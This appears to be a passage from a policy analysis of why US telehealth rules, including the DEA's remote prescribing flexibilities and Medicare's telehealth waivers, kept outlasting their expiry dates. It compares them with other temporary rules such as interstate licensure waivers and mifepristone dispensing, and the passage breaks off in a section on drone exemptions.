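After the two postponements, the buprenorphine and veterans' rules took effect on 31 December 2025. The agencies published the fourth extension the same day, and it took effect the next day with fewer requirements for prescribers. Prescribers had to be registered with the DEA or exempt from registration, prescribe for a legitimate medical purpose, use an approved telecommunications link, and follow the ordinary rules for controlled prescriptions. The extension did not require a database check or an earlier examination by a colleague, and it set no six-month limit.

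The DEA acknowledged that the extension "imposes fewer requirements than the Two Final Rules". It treated the extension and the rules as separate legal authorities and let prescribers choose which to use, so the stricter conditions applied only to prescriptions issued under one of the two rules.

A doctor treating opioid addiction could therefore rely on the temporary rule to keep prescribing past six months without ever seeing the patient. State law or employers still required some clinicians to meet similar conditions, but under federal prescribing law both sets of safeguards were optional for all of 2026. The DEA learned very little that year about whether the six-month limit prevents diversion or drives patients out of treatment, since anyone who found the limit inconvenient could avoid it.

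The DEA still had only second-hand figures on the scale of remote prescribing when the agencies issued the fourth extension. They could have asked for data, but the extension imposed no record-keeping or reporting duties.

### The legal case for a fourth extension

To use the exception for "other circumstances", the DEA and HHS must find that remote prescribing is consistent with "effective controls against diversion" and with public health and safety. They based that finding for the fourth extension on the extension being "of limited duration".

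A time limit caps the total harm a permission can cause before someone reviews it, but doesn't reduce the harm it causes each month. Relying on the time limit was reasonable in May 2023, because the agencies were adding six months to an emergency measure while they read comments on its replacement. The argument was much weaker by December 2025. That extension lasted only a year, but the amended regulation describes a single period of authorisation from 12 May 2023 to 31 December 2026, more than three and a half years. If the agencies may judge each renewal by its own length, they can make the same finding every year indefinitely.

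After nearly six years of remote prescribing, experience would have been a better basis for the extension. When the DEA announced it, the agency said it supported telehealth access "but not at the expense of public safety" (DEA 2025). Yet the figures in the extension itself all concern access to care, and none measures diversion. The most striking comes from the Medicare lapse of autumn 2025. An analysis of medical records by Ateev Mehrotra and colleagues found that telemedicine visits by patients in traditional Medicare fell by 24 percent in the first 17 days. In several states, including Florida and New York, they fell by close to 40 percent or more.

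The Medicare lapse is an imperfect comparison. Medicare stopped paying for most remote visits, and some patients presumably went to a clinic instead or waited. If the DEA's flexibility had expired, the prescriptions themselves would have become illegal, so the disruption could well have been worse. The Medicare data still support the agencies' point about public health, which the Act also told them to consider, but they provide no evidence about diversion.

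The agencies also skipped public comment. US law normally requires an agency to publish a proposal and consider responses before it makes a rule, but allows an exception for "good cause". The DEA and HHS argued that they had no time to do this before the flexibility expired on 31 December 2025, and that patients would suffer if it lapsed. Both points were true when the DEA's administrator, Terrance Cole, signed the extension on 15 December. But the agencies had chosen the 31 December deadline themselves thirteen months earlier. They had taken comments on the 2023 proposals for 30 days and on the 2025 proposal for 60, so they could have held a short consultation on another extension within the year.

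In the agencies' favour, the public had already sent nearly 45,000 comments on remote prescribing across the two rounds. Another round might have added little on whether to allow it at all, but it could have helped settle what conditions a fourth extension should carry, which nobody had asked the public about. The argument from urgency also gets stronger the longer an agency waits, because an expiry would harm patients no matter who caused the delay.

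The estimate of costs and benefits has a similar gap. The agencies measured the extension's cost against the rules already in place and put it at zero, reasoning that the extension neither created nor removed any requirement. But they also credited it with saving patients $17.2 million, a figure that makes sense only if the alternative is letting the flexibility expire. Compared with that alternative, any extra diversion would be a cost. The agencies also took the savings figure from the January 2025 proposal rather than estimating it again.

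### What the final rule requires

The Alliance for Connected Care, a coalition that lobbies for telehealth, tracked the last steps in *Days Until Fourth Extension Runs Out*. The White House budget office began its review of the final rule on 25 August 2026. Cole signed the rule on 30 November, and it appeared two days later, a month before the flexibility was due to end.

The rule creates two registrations. A Telemedicine Prescribing Registration lets a clinician prescribe drugs in Schedules III to V, such as Xanax or buprenorphine, to patients they have never examined. An Advanced Telemedicine Prescribing Registration adds Schedule II, which includes Adderall and Ritalin. Clinicians who prescribe only to patients they have examined in person need neither. The rule also keeps the Ryan Haight Act's other exceptions, so a doctor could still start a patient on buprenorphine under the 2025 rule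 without a special registration.

The advanced registration is open to seven specialties: psychiatry, hospice care, palliative care, long-term care, paediatrics, neurology and oncology. Psychiatric nurse practitioners and physician assistants can also qualify if they hold a certification in the specialty, according to Kuntz (2026) in *Telehealth Stimulant Prescribing Survives the DEA's Final Rule*. Those without one need a formal practice agreement with a doctor who has the registration.

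Clinicians also need a state registration from the DEA for each state where they treat patients, unless the rule exempts them. The DEA charges $55 per state every three years, so a clinician with patients in all fifty would pay about $2,750. Before, as Backus notes, doctors generally needed a full DEA registration in the patient's state, so the cheaper state registration should make it easier to keep a patient who moves. The laws of both the clinician's state and the patient's state still apply, and Kuntz expects them to restrict some nurse practitioners and physician assistants regardless of what the DEA allows.

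The dates matter as much as the terms, because the duties arrive in stages.

| Date | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 1 January 2027 | The rule takes effect |
| About 15 June 2027 | The DEA expects to open applications |
| 15 August 2027 | The temporary authority ends, except for clinicians with an application pending |
| 1 January 2028 | Pharmacies start reporting remote prescriptions, and prescriptions must carry the new registration details |
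| 1 January 2032 | Prescribers start their own reporting |

The rule will be in force for more than five months before anyone can apply for its main registration. Doctors can keep prescribing under the 2020 terms until mid-August, so the final rule extends those terms for a fifth time as well as replacing them. Anyone who applies by 15 August may keep prescribing until the DEA has dealt with the application.

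This time, if nobody acts before 15 August 2027, a permanent system will take over instead of the 2008 in-person requirement. Some patients will still lose access. For example, a family doctor can prescribe Adderall remotely to a new patient today but is not in one of the seven specialties. When the temporary authority ends, that doctor will have to see the patient in person once, or the patient will have to find a specialist.

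The reporting dates are harder to defend. Pharmacies and the makers of health-record software need time to change their systems, but the first pharmacy reports will come nearly eight years after the DEA allowed remote prescribing, and the first prescriber reports nearly twelve. The DEA made its permanent decision before collecting these reports, the reverse of the order MedPAC advised for Medicare, so they can only inform later changes to the rule.

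### What the DEA dropped from its proposal

| Provision | January 2025 proposal | Final rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remote share of a clinician's Schedule II prescriptions | No more than half | No cap |
| Location, for Schedule II | Prescriber and patient in the same state | No same-state requirement |
| Telehealth companies | Separate platform registration | None |
| Database checks | All states after three years; until then the patient's state, the prescriber's state and states that share data with either | No nationwide check; the three interim checks, plus any state where the prescriber has reason to believe the patient could fill the prescription |
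| Specialties allowed Schedule II | Six | Seven, with oncology added |
| DEA numbers on a prescription | Up to four | One, with a state suffix |

The DEA dropped the nationwide database check because comments and a review of state law convinced it that the check was impracticable. The proposal would have required the three interim checks for three years. The final rule makes them permanent and adds a fourth, which could cover a neighbouring state, a state where the patient often travels, or one where they live for part of the year. For the first three years, prescribers will therefore have to search at least as many databases as under the proposal, and will have to judge for themselves when they have searched enough.

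The same-state requirement would have been an odd safeguard to keep. It would have stopped a psychiatrist in Las Vegas from remotely prescribing these drugs to a patient over the border in Arizona, while allowing a prescription mill to operate across California. Its one clear advantage was that regulators in one state would have had authority over both prescriber and patient.

Losing the cap and the platform registration matters more, because both targeted the way prescription mills operate. When the DEA revokes the registration of one of a mill's doctors, the company can hire another. A platform registration would have let the DEA refuse or revoke the registration of the company itself. The agency is no longer pursuing it "at this time", so it could return to the idea. For now, the special registration puts its duties on clinicians and pharmacies, and companies answer mainly to prosecutors.

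The surviving parts of the DEA's original plan mostly give the agency information. It will have a list of clinicians who prescribe controlled drugs to patients they have never met, which it did not need while any registered practitioner could do so. From 2028, the number on each remote prescription will also identify it as remote, so that analysts can compare remote and in-person prescribing. These measures should make prescription mills easier to find, but they don't stop them from opening.

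### How doctors, telehealth companies and critics responded

Telehealth companies got most of what they wanted. ATA Action (2026) called the rule a landmark, and its executive director, Kyle Zebley, said the rule could accommodate nationwide, fully virtual prescribing practices. The cap and the same-state requirement would have prevented this for Schedule II drugs. The group also welcomed the absence of new blanket limits on patients per clinician or days' supply per prescription.

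It also objects, on grounds of access, that primary care doctors cannot get the advanced registration and that the new database standard is open-ended. It wanted the DEA to tell pharmacists which "red flags" should make them hesitate over a remote prescription, but the DEA declined. This refusal may matter more to patients than the length of the specialty list, because a pharmacist who is unsure about a legal prescription can refuse to fill it.

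Psychiatrists had the most at stake among doctors, because so many of the drugs they prescribe are controlled. The American Psychiatric Association had warned the DEA that the 50 percent cap "could lead to significant disruptions in patient care", according to *New Rule Allows Controlled Substance Prescribing Via Telehealth* (2026) in Psychiatric News, which the association publishes. Its chief executive, Marketa Wills, told patients that their telehealth care was not ending. Sid Khurana, the Las Vegas psychiatrist, told Backus that the change was "better late than never" and that patients in his practice miss in-person appointments twice as often as remote ones. That is only one practice, but it suggests that an in-person requirement can interrupt treatment even for people who could in principle get to the clinic.

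The AMA had also opposed the cap and the nationwide check. Its *DEA strikes balance in telemedicine rule for controlled substances* adds that the DEA accepted the association's requests to include oncologists and to let patients prove their identity with photo documents other than government ones. ABHW (2026), which represents mental health insurers whose plans cover about 200 million people, was more measured and welcomed "key elements" of the rule. The insurers' support carries some weight because they pay for much of this care. They can gain from cheaper access to treatment but have no obvious interest in paying for needless prescriptions.

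The critics are less organised. Kuntz reports that some commenters on the proposal were concerned about overprescribing of stimulants. According to Backus, others have warned that doctors may miss signs of addiction without an examination, and that high-volume practices may escape proper oversight. Dan Reck, who runs the opioid addiction treatment company MATClinics, gave the most specific warning at the DEA's 2023 listening sessions. He predicted that some telemedicine-only providers would become "buprenorphine mills", like the painkiller mills that had flourished earlier, unless the DEA required regular in-person visits and drug testing.

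Reck's company competes with the providers he was criticising, so he had a commercial reason to want those visits. Losing access to buprenorphine can also endanger patients, so the comparison with painkiller mills is inexact. His point about incentives is harder to dismiss, because a provider paid per remote patient has little reason to turn anyone away. The final rule does not require the visits he asked for. For buprenorphine, it relies on database checks and, from 2028, pharmacy reports, which the DEA will have to examine closely to detect a mill.

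## Why expiry dates are hard to enforce

Congress and the DEA could each have ended their telehealth flexibilities by letting a deadline pass. Neither has done so on purpose in more than six years, and when Medicare's waivers did lapse, Medicare later paid for telehealth visits made during the gap. Budget scoring and slow rulemaking help explain why the flexibilities stayed temporary, but not why the old rules never came back. Explaining that requires looking at what happens to patients, clinics and regulators while a temporary rule is in force.

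### How a temporary rule gathers support

Expiry dates become hard to enforce once people use what a waiver allows, even if use later falls. CMS's *Medicare Telehealth Trends Report* (2026) covers traditional Medicare, in which the government pays clinicians for each service. In 2020, 14.8 million patients had at least one telehealth service, or 48 percent of those who received a kind of care Medicare would pay for remotely. By 2024 this had fallen to 6.7 million, or 25 percent.

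In 2020 many people used video visits to avoid clinics, but by 2024 most could have gone back. The patients who kept using telehealth were probably harder to move to in-person care. In a Brown University research brief, *Medicare Telehealth Flexibilities at Risk with Government Shutdown*, Mehrotra, Barnett and colleagues (2025) counted 11.1 million telehealth visits by 4.3 million patients in the first half of 2025. The most common reasons were mental health conditions and chronic illnesses such as diabetes and high blood pressure, which need repeated visits, so ending coverage interrupts ongoing treatment.

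By then, telehealth made up only about 5 percent of outpatient visits, but nearly 470,000 clinicians, or 30 percent of those who saw Medicare patients, had provided at least one telehealth visit. Few of them depended on telehealth for most of their income, but almost every member of Congress would have had constituents who used it.

*Temporary Legislation* (Gersen 2007), an article on laws that expire automatically, offers a simple way to estimate what a temporary law is worth to a firm deciding whether to invest. Suppose the law brings the firm a benefit v each year, and the firm values a benefit one year away at δ times the same benefit today. A permanent law is then worth v + δv + δ²v + … = v/(1 − δ). If δ is 0.95, the permanent law is worth 20v, while a one-year law with no chance of renewal is worth only v.

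Gersen points out that a real law's chance of renewal is unknown. If the firm puts the chance of each yearly renewal at p, the value becomes v/(1 − pδ), which is 1.9v at p = 0.5 and 10.3v at p = 0.95. A firm that has seen several renewals will reasonably raise its estimate of p and invest more, so it will have more to lose at the next deadline. A lapse should lower that estimate again. Mehrotra and colleagues describe providers planning their staffing and technology around the possibility of telehealth disappearing with little notice.

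Meanwhile, the people who would have to apply the old rule lose practice. By October 2025 Medicare had not enforced its 2019 limits for five and a half years, and some clinicians had never worked under them. This step is the hardest to document, but CMS's response when the waivers lapsed may be a sign of it. Mondaq's *Medicare Telehealth Flexibilities Have Expired* reports that, with the old limits back in law, the agency told its contractors to hold claims to avoid reprocessing them if Congress restored the waivers.

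Expiry dates are hard to enforce partly because ending a temporary rule does visible harm at once, while the harm from keeping it is spread out or unmeasured. A patient who loses a telehealth appointment knows why. The cost of the waivers, which CBO estimates at about $2.1 billion in fiscal 2027, is spread across everyone who pays taxes or Medicare premiums, and hardly any of them will notice it.

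Remote prescribing shows the same imbalance. The DEA had a number for the disruption that an expiry would cause, but none for drug diversion. The number was an estimate that about 16 percent of 44.6 million controlled-drug prescriptions in 2024 had no prior in-person examination. This unpublished, second-hand estimate is weak evidence. Nothing indicates how well the organisations behind it represent the country, and it counts prescriptions rather than patients. If each patient received one prescription a month, the 7 million without an examination would belong to roughly 580,000 people.

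The harm can also begin before the deadline. Fierce Healthcare's *DEA issues 4th extension of telehealth controlled substance flexibilities* quotes a letter advocates sent the agency with 25 days left in 2025. Clinics were booking patients at least 30 days ahead, so they were already making appointments that might be illegal. An agency that waits until the last month therefore can't end a flexibility without disrupting appointments already booked.

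### What happened when Medicare's waivers lapsed

The lapse of the telehealth waivers in October and November 2025 is the best evidence of what happens when waivers expire. Mehrotra and colleagues studied it using Epic Cosmos, a database of patient records from more than 1,600 hospitals and 37,000 clinics. They compared office and telemedicine visits by adults on Medicare in the first 17 days of October with those from 1 July to 29 September. In traditional Medicare, telemedicine's share of visits fell by 24 percent.

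In its fourth extension, the DEA described this as a 24 percent reduction in telemedicine visits. The drop in video's share of visits and the drop in the number of video visits are close in size, but the difference matters for interpretation. If a clinic sees 100 patients a week, five of them by video, and one of the five comes in person instead, the video share falls from 5 percent to 4 percent and nobody misses care. If that patient cancels, the share falls to 4 out of 99, which is almost the same. The brief's measure therefore doesn't show whether patients switched to in-person visits or missed care.

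The brief also found a 13 percent fall among patients in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that Medicare pays to cover some of its members. These plans can cover more telehealth than traditional Medicare does, so the lapse did not require them to stop covering it. If their decline had an unrelated cause, such as the time of year, the lapse accounts for only about half of the 24 percent. If clinics paused video visits for all their Medicare patients because they were unsure of the rules, the lapse accounts for all of both declines.

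Figures for commercially insured patients make the second explanation more likely. This Week Health's *Telehealth Usage Declines In All U.S. Regions Except the Midwest, Report Says* puts telehealth at 4.9 percent of claim lines in October, down from 5.0 percent. FAIR Health's *In November, the Percentage of Patients with a Telehealth Claim Increased Nationally* (2026) confirms that this data series excludes Medicare. Telehealth use outside Medicare therefore barely changed that month. For the first month at least, the figures also count against the warning in ATA Action's *Day 14 of the Telehealth Shutdown* that commercial insurers might soon follow Medicare.

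The brief reports declines of nearly 40 percent or more in Florida, Louisiana, Washington, Tennessee, Maryland, Oklahoma and New York. These figures combine traditional Medicare with Medicare Advantage, so they cannot be compared directly with the national figure of 24 percent. The brief does not explain why the states differed so much.

The data also cover only 17 days of a six-week lapse, with no comparison to the same weeks in 2024. The data come from organisations that use Epic's software, so they probably miss many small practices and companies that offer only remote care. The brief does not separate mental health visits, for which home coverage is permanent, from the visits that lost coverage. Separating them would have helped show how much of the decline came from the law and how much from confusion.

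Later data add little. CMS's annual figures show 6.4 million telehealth users in 2025, about 370,000 fewer than in 2024, and the share of patients using telehealth fell from 25 to 23 percent. *Telehealth claims continue to fall, as eligibility wavers* (Kyles, 2026) suggests that the shutdown and uncertainty over renewal might have caused the decline.

The shutdown can explain only part of the decline. CMS counts anyone with at least one telehealth service in the year, so the lapse removes only people whose only remote visits would have fallen in those six weeks. The annual total and the Brown count for January to June together imply that about 80,000 people a week had their first remote visit of the year in the second half. A 24 percent cut for six weeks would remove roughly 115,000 of them, less than a third of the decline. This estimate is crude, and the two sources count slightly different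 things. The rest of the decline may continue the trend since 2020, or reflect claims that had not yet reached CMS, which calls its figures preliminary.

### Two readings of the lapse

Supporters of telehealth see the lapse as proof of how valuable access is, as the DEA did when it used Medicare's experience to justify its own extension. The Alliance for Connected Care's *Medicare Telehealth Impact Statements* (2026), published in January, the month of the next deadline, collected accounts from patients and providers, including a patient who missed an immunologist appointment and was left without a treatment order. The accounts are believable, but a lobbying group chose them, and they cannot show how common such cases were.

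The lapse may instead show only that ending coverage abruptly is disruptive. Clinics and patients had planned on coverage continuing, and withdrawing almost anything under those conditions causes trouble, whether or not it was worth having. To choose between the two interpretations, we would need to know whether patients who lost video visits went without care and whether their health suffered.

Scattered reports from hospitals suggest that many patients found a substitute for video visits. According to *Health systems pause Medicare telehealth visits during government shutdown* in Becker's Hospital Review, Nebraska Medicine asked Medicare patients with upcoming video visits to come in person or pay for the visit themselves. About a third cancelled the video appointment, and most of those tried to rebook in person. Scripps Health in San Diego moved more than 400 appointments to its clinics.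 It kept over 600 as video visits because those patients belonged to its accountable care organisation, a group of providers that works under separate Medicare rules.

That gives some support to the second reading. But rebooking takes time, and a patient who has asked for an in-person appointment has not yet been seen. The reports also don't show what happened to the people who cancelled and did not rebook, who may well have been the least able to travel.

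The lapse was also unlike a real expiry because few people believed it would last. Mercy, a 50-hospital system, continued its video visits and hoped for back pay. Mass General Brigham, Sanford Health and New York City's public hospitals also continued, while the American Telemedicine Association estimated that about 30 percent of hospitals and health systems had stopped. Mehrotra and colleagues attribute the decline to clinicians' uncertainty about retroactive payment. The 24 percent therefore partly reflects how many clinics were willing to continue in the hope that Congress would approve back pay. If everyone had known that the waivers had ended permanently, telehealth would surely have fallen further. The harm per lost visit might have been smaller, though, since clinics would have had a reason to open more in-person appointments.

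Ending telehealth coverage gradually would have tested how losing it affected patients. Congress could have announced a firm date well in advance, ruled out back pay, and ended coverage for some patients or regions before others. Analysts could then have compared total visits, emergency visits and hospital admissions between patients who had lost coverage and those who still had it, and identified who failed to find a substitute. If these were mostly housebound patients, for example, a narrow permanent exception might have preserved most of the benefit.

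The DEA came close to an experiment in slow withdrawal in 2023, when it proposed a phase-out, later abandoned, that would have applied to new patients a year before existing ones. Such experiments may be rare partly because a slow withdrawal gives its opponents time to organise.

### What theories of temporary law predict

Scholars have offered several explanations of why temporary measures last, and each fits part of the telehealth record.

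Gersen notes that temporary and permanent laws differ formally only in what happens by default. A permanent law survives as long as its supporters can block a repeal, but to continue, a temporary law must win a new majority and clear every committee and procedural hurdle again. He concludes that blocking a renewal takes less political effort than repealing a law early, which implies that temporary laws should be easier to end.

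Telehealth had few organised enemies, so it barely tested that prediction. But the underlying point about the effort of renewal explains a good deal, because the risk of a lapse depended on how hard a measure was to renew and hardly at all on how many people wanted it. The Medicare waivers, which only Congress could renew, lapsed twice despite support from both parties, while the DEA's flexibility never did. PBS's *Medicare patients go without needed treatment as government shutdown disrupts telehealth* reports that Congress was poised to extend the waivers before 30 September, but budget talks stalled and the vote never took place.

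Gersen also argues that temporary laws produce better decisions, because legislators can use what they have learned since the first vote. He traces the idea to Alexander Hamilton, who defended the two-year limit on army funding by arguing that it would force Congress to debate the matter again. But Gersen admits that legislators may review a renewal less carefully than a new law, which weakens Hamilton's case.

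The telehealth extensions did allow time for research. *Telemedicine Adoption, US Ambulatory Visits, and Total Medical Spending, 2019-2023* states that policymakers extended the flexibilities to learn how telemedicine affects the use of care and spending. Some of this research addressed the old fear that easy access would multiply visits. A study of 60.5 million patients, *The volume of outpatient office visits did not increase*, grouped medical specialties by how far they had adopted telehealth. After the pandemic, remote visits made up 5.3 percent of the total in the lowest group and 43.8 percent in the highest. Total visits fell in every group, by 14 percent in the lowest and 18 percent in the highest.

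If telehealth mainly added visits, the specialties that used it most should have seen the smallest fall in visits. The study does not settle the budget question, because specialties differ in many other ways and the study counted visits, not spending. It is still the kind of evidence Gersen expects a temporary law to generate. Gersen's prediction fails at the next step, because Congress passed the 2024 and 2025 renewals to meet funding deadlines.

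The work of Paul Pierson, a political scientist, better explains the popularity of the waivers. His 1993 article *When Effect Becomes Cause* argued that policies create their own politics by giving groups resources to defend and leading people into commitments that are hard to undo. His book on Reagan and Thatcher, *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994), added that cutting a programme is harder than starting one, because the losses fall on particular people who notice them while the gains are spread widely. The tens of thousands of comments on the DEA's 2023 proposals largely fit this theory. But it explains less well why Congress, with so many grateful constituents, never made the Medicare waivers permanent. Popularity kept lawmakers from opposing telehealth, but it didn't give them a reason to find $20 billion for it.

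In *Libertarian Paternalism, Path Dependence, and Temporary Law*, Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams (2013) propose temporary law as a kind of "nudge", a way to steer people towards better choices while leaving them free to choose. The waivers led millions of patients to try video care, and many kept using it. But a nudge should be able to end once the habit has formed, and a Medicare patient's habit of seeing a doctor by video lasts only while Medicare pays for it.

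In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs described a "ratchet" in American history, in which the government takes on new powers during wars and depressions and afterwards gives up only some of them. He attributed much of this to changed beliefs about what is normal. Telehealth followed a similar pattern, surging in 2020 and then falling partway back to a level far above the old one.

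Higgs was writing about the growth of government power, though, which fits Medicare, since it now pays for more, but not the DEA. The DEA gave up a control in the emergency, and the final rule it published in December 2026 will restore only part of it when the temporary authority ends in August 2027. These cases therefore support the more general claim, that a crisis resets what people regard as normal, better than the specific claim about the size of the state.

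The most sceptical account comes from work on expiring tax provisions. In *Lasting Legislation*, Kysar (2011) notes that Congress had more than a hundred of these at the start of the century, up from fewer than two dozen in the early 1990s. She argues that sunsets make laws look cheap, disrupt planning, and let Congress draw more "rents" from interest groups, meaning the benefits that lobbies give legislators in return for favourable laws. A group that wins a permanent law can stop supplying these benefits, whereas one that faces expiry every year or two has to keep supplying them. Gersen also allows that a series of temporary laws may bring legislators more in total than a permanent law, although a single temporary law should bring them less.

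Kysar's points about cost and planning closely match the telehealth record. At each extension, Congress recorded a fraction of the long-run cost and kept the effects off its pay-as-you-go scorecards, which is one of the evasions she describes. Her objection to temporary laws is weaker for emergencies and experiments, and stronger where Congress sets an expiry date for budget reasons. The Medicare waivers began as an emergency measure, but by December 2024, when Congress cut a planned two-year extension to 90 days, it was setting their expiry date for budget reasons.

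The claim that legislators kept the waivers temporary in order to hear from lobbyists is harder to judge. Lobbyists came back at every deadline. *First Day of the Telehealth Shutdown* records that ATA Action wrote to President Trump and the leaders of both chambers on the first day of the lapse. But the lobbyists were asking for permanence, and their presence does not prove why legislators kept the waivers temporary. Comparing lobbying disclosures and campaign donations with the deadlines would be a fairer test.

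The other telehealth provisions offer a rough substitute for that test. Congress made the rule for high-deductible insurance plans permanent and gave hospital care at home a long extension. Both choices are easier to explain by the budget than by a wish to keep lobbies paying. If that wish were the main reason for expiry dates, Congress would have had no reason to give them up on cheap provisions.

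## Temporary rules that ended and temporary rules that lasted

Medicare's waivers and the DEA's flexibility have lasted past every deadline set for them, but other temporary rules have not. Two other pandemic measures that helped many of the same doctors and patients mostly ended on schedule. A third relaxed the rules on an abortion drug, and the government made that change permanent and then reopened the question. Two older cases, on commercial drones and on taxes on internet access, show what happened to temporary rules for new technology outside a pandemic.

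### Privacy rules for video calls

HHS's promise not to penalise doctors for using ordinary video apps lasted from 17 March 2020 to 11 May 2023, the day the emergency ended. HHS's *Notice of Expiration of Certain Notifications of Enforcement Discretion* (2023) announced the end a month ahead, along with the end of three other pandemic leniencies under the health privacy rules. It also gave doctors a 90-day transition, through 9 August, during which HHS would still overlook breaches made in good faith.

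Clinics depended on this leniency more than patients did. A clinic that had been using FaceTime could keep seeing the same patients by video if it switched to a product that met the privacy rules, and vendors already sold such products. The transition gave clinics time to switch, and Goodwin's *Telehealth HIPAA Compliance Flexibilities Extended as the Public Health Emergency Ends* (2023) describes it as a period for changing operations. The American Hospital Association (2023), which had lobbied for relief from penalties, reminded its members of the deadline on the last day and pointed them to guidance on offering telephone visits within the rules.

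HHS's lenient enforcement of the privacy rules was also easy to end legally, because the rules had stayed in force and HHS had nothing to write or repeal. The end of the emergency set the date, so HHS did not have to find out how often consumer apps had exposed patients' information. The policy therefore ended without producing much evidence about whether it had been safe.

### Doctors treating patients in other states

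In the United States, a doctor normally needs a licence from the state where the patient is. Juan Andino, a urologist quoted in Michigan Medicine's *Doctors across state borders*, said that with only a Michigan licence he could not see a patient in Ohio by video, even one who lived 45 minutes away. During the pandemic, all fifty states let out-of-state clinicians treat their residents remotely.

According to MMIT's *How Will Interstate Telehealth Licensure Waivers’ Expiration Impact Medicare Beneficiaries?*, Medicare patients received 17,286 out-of-state telehealth services in the first quarter of 2020 and 171,754 in the second. That was still a small percentage of all outpatient visits.

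States started ending the waivers in 2021, while the federal emergency was still in effect. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *What Eliminating Barriers to Interstate Telehealth Taught Us During the Pandemic* projected that only about a dozen would last through that year. A few states, including Arizona, West Virginia and Florida, passed permanent laws that let out-of-state doctors register to treat their residents remotely. Elsewhere, doctors went back to applying for a full licence in each state. *Telehealth Policy Determinants during the COVID-19 Public Health Emergency* found that whether states adopted and kept telehealth changes depended mainly on public health shocks, health policy factors and the governor's politics, and less on socioeconomic conditions.

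States ended their waivers at different times, so researchers could compare states that had ended them with states that had not. Bressman et al. (2023) did this in JAMA Network Open. According to Harvard Medical School, they used insurance claims from Elevance, a large insurer, for January 2019 to June 2022. Waivers had expired in Colorado, Maine and Wisconsin and continued in five other states, including California and New York. Penn LDI's *A Big Boost for Patients That Largely Went Away* reports that expiry was associated with 24 percent lower odds that a patient would keep seeing an out-of-state doctor, by video or in person.

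If half of these relationships would otherwise have continued, odds 24 percent lower mean that about 43 percent did, a drop of about 14 percent in the number of patients who stayed with their doctor. The effect was strongest when doctor and patient lived more than 200 miles apart. Continuity did not fall where the doctor already held a licence in the patient's state, which suggests that losing legal permission caused the decline.

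The 2025 Medicare lapse did not show whether patients who lose video visits go to the clinic instead. A study published in November 2023 found that they mostly did not, at least with the same doctor. Some presumably found a doctor nearer home, and the study did not show whether anyone's health suffered. It is still better evidence than the Medicare figures because it has a comparison group and counts both in-person and remote visits. It came out too late to influence most of the states, which had already let their waivers expire.

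### In-person dispensing of mifepristone

Mifepristone is one of two drugs usually taken together to end an early pregnancy. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 2000 with special safety restrictions, including a requirement that patients collect it in person at a clinic, medical office or hospital. In 2021 the FDA said it would stop enforcing that requirement, and the drug has been available by post since then, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Extends Order Allowing Abortion Pills by Mail* (2026). In January 2023 the FDA removed the requirement permanently, so certified pharmacies could also dispense the drug.

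Many patients now rely on the change. Telehealth accounted for more than 27 percent of US abortions in the first half of 2025, according to figures that News From The States cites from the Society of Family Planning, a research and advocacy group. Clinicians provided nearly 15,000 of these abortions a month under "shield laws", state laws that protect clinicians who prescribe to patients in states that ban abortion.

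Unlike the DEA, the FDA had studies of outcomes to draw on when it made its leniency permanent. One study, by Abigail Aiken and colleagues (BJOG, 2021), covered England and Wales, which allowed remote medical abortion from spring 2020. It compared 22,158 medical abortions from before the change with 29,984 from after it. About three in five of the later cases involved no in-person visit. Treatment succeeded without further intervention in 98.2 percent of cases before the change and 98.8 percent after. Serious complications occurred in 0.04 percent before and 0.02 percent after.

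The sample is large and the result is reassuring, but the study did not assign patients at random and could count only complications that the clinics learned about. British patients could also go to a local, legal provider if something went wrong. A patient in Louisiana who receives pills from a doctor in New York is in a different position, and the study cannot show how much that matters.

The main evidence on the other side is a newer report, published in April 2025 by the Ethics & Public Policy Center, a conservative group. It claims that one in ten patients who take abortion pills has an adverse event. HHS then agreed to conduct its own review, according to Bloomberg Government's *Abortion Pill Order Sets Clock on Long-Awaited HHS Safety Study*. UCLA Law's *The Mifepristone Litigation and Federal Action Tracker*, from a centre that supports abortion rights, notes that more than 260 researchers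 have criticised the report's methods. The report's rate is several hundred times the British one, and a gap that wide probably comes more from what each study counted as an adverse event than from differences between the patients.

The FDA's review began in September 2025, and Louisiana sued the agency the next month. The state argues that the FDA relied on flawed or missing data, and that the Comstock Act, an 1873 law, forbids mailing abortion drugs. It also claims that it was harmed. JURIST's *US federal appeals court blocks mail-order abortion pill* reports that the state cites nearly 1,000 illegal abortions a month that it says the 2023 rule made possible, and about $92,000 in Medicaid costs for two women's emergency care.

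The courts have since moved in several directions.

- On 7 April 2026 a federal judge in Louisiana paused the case until the FDA finished its review. He thought the state was likely to win but left the 2023 rule in place.
- On 1 May the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals ordered the in-person requirement back. JURIST reports that the FDA had acknowledged in court that it had not adequately studied whether remote prescribing was safe.
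- On 14 May the Supreme Court suspended that order until the appeal is over, including any later petition to the Supreme Court itself. Justice Alito dissented. According to JURIST's *Supreme Court preserves telehealth access to abortion pill mifepristone pending appeal* (2026), he argued that the drug's makers had not shown irreparable injury and that the FDA was not enforcing the requirement anyway.
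- On 9 September the Fifth Circuit heard the appeal, and its judges pressed Louisiana on whether it had standing, meaning a direct enough injury to sue (Law360's *5th Circ. Appears Skeptical Of La. Abortion Pill Suit*).

The FDA told the Louisiana court in October that it expected to finish the safety evaluation by March 2027 (Law360, *FDA Expects Mifepristone Safety Review Results By March*). A Texas court paused a broader suit by Florida and Texas, which also challenges the original approval, until 1 December 2026 at the latest.

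Other plaintiffs say that the FDA kept too many restrictions in 2023. In July 2025, a judge in Washington State found the FDA's review reasonable. Federal judges in Hawaii and Virginia agreed with the plaintiffs, in October 2025 and July 2026, and sent the matter back to the agency. The FDA therefore has to defend the same decision against people who want more restrictions and people who want fewer.

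If the FDA's study is well designed, it could settle whether remote dispensing causes more complications, but not Louisiana's complaint that the federal rule defeats its abortion ban. Alliance Defending Freedom's *5th Circuit temporarily halts Biden-era abortion-by-mail scheme*, from a legal group that opposes abortion, raises that complaint alongside the risk to women. Safety evidence gives these opponents a way into court, though their main objection isn't about safety. Louisiana would presumably still object to the rule if the drug carried no medical risk.

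### Drone exemptions before the general rule

Until 2014, an American business that wanted to fly a drone had to meet requirements written for crewed aircraft, including a certificate of airworthiness. In 2012 Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to write drone rules by 30 September 2015, according to Bard College. In the meantime, Section 333 of the same law let the agency exempt individual operators whose flights posed little risk. FAA's *Section 333* describes the exemptions as an interim policy until the rule for small drones was final.

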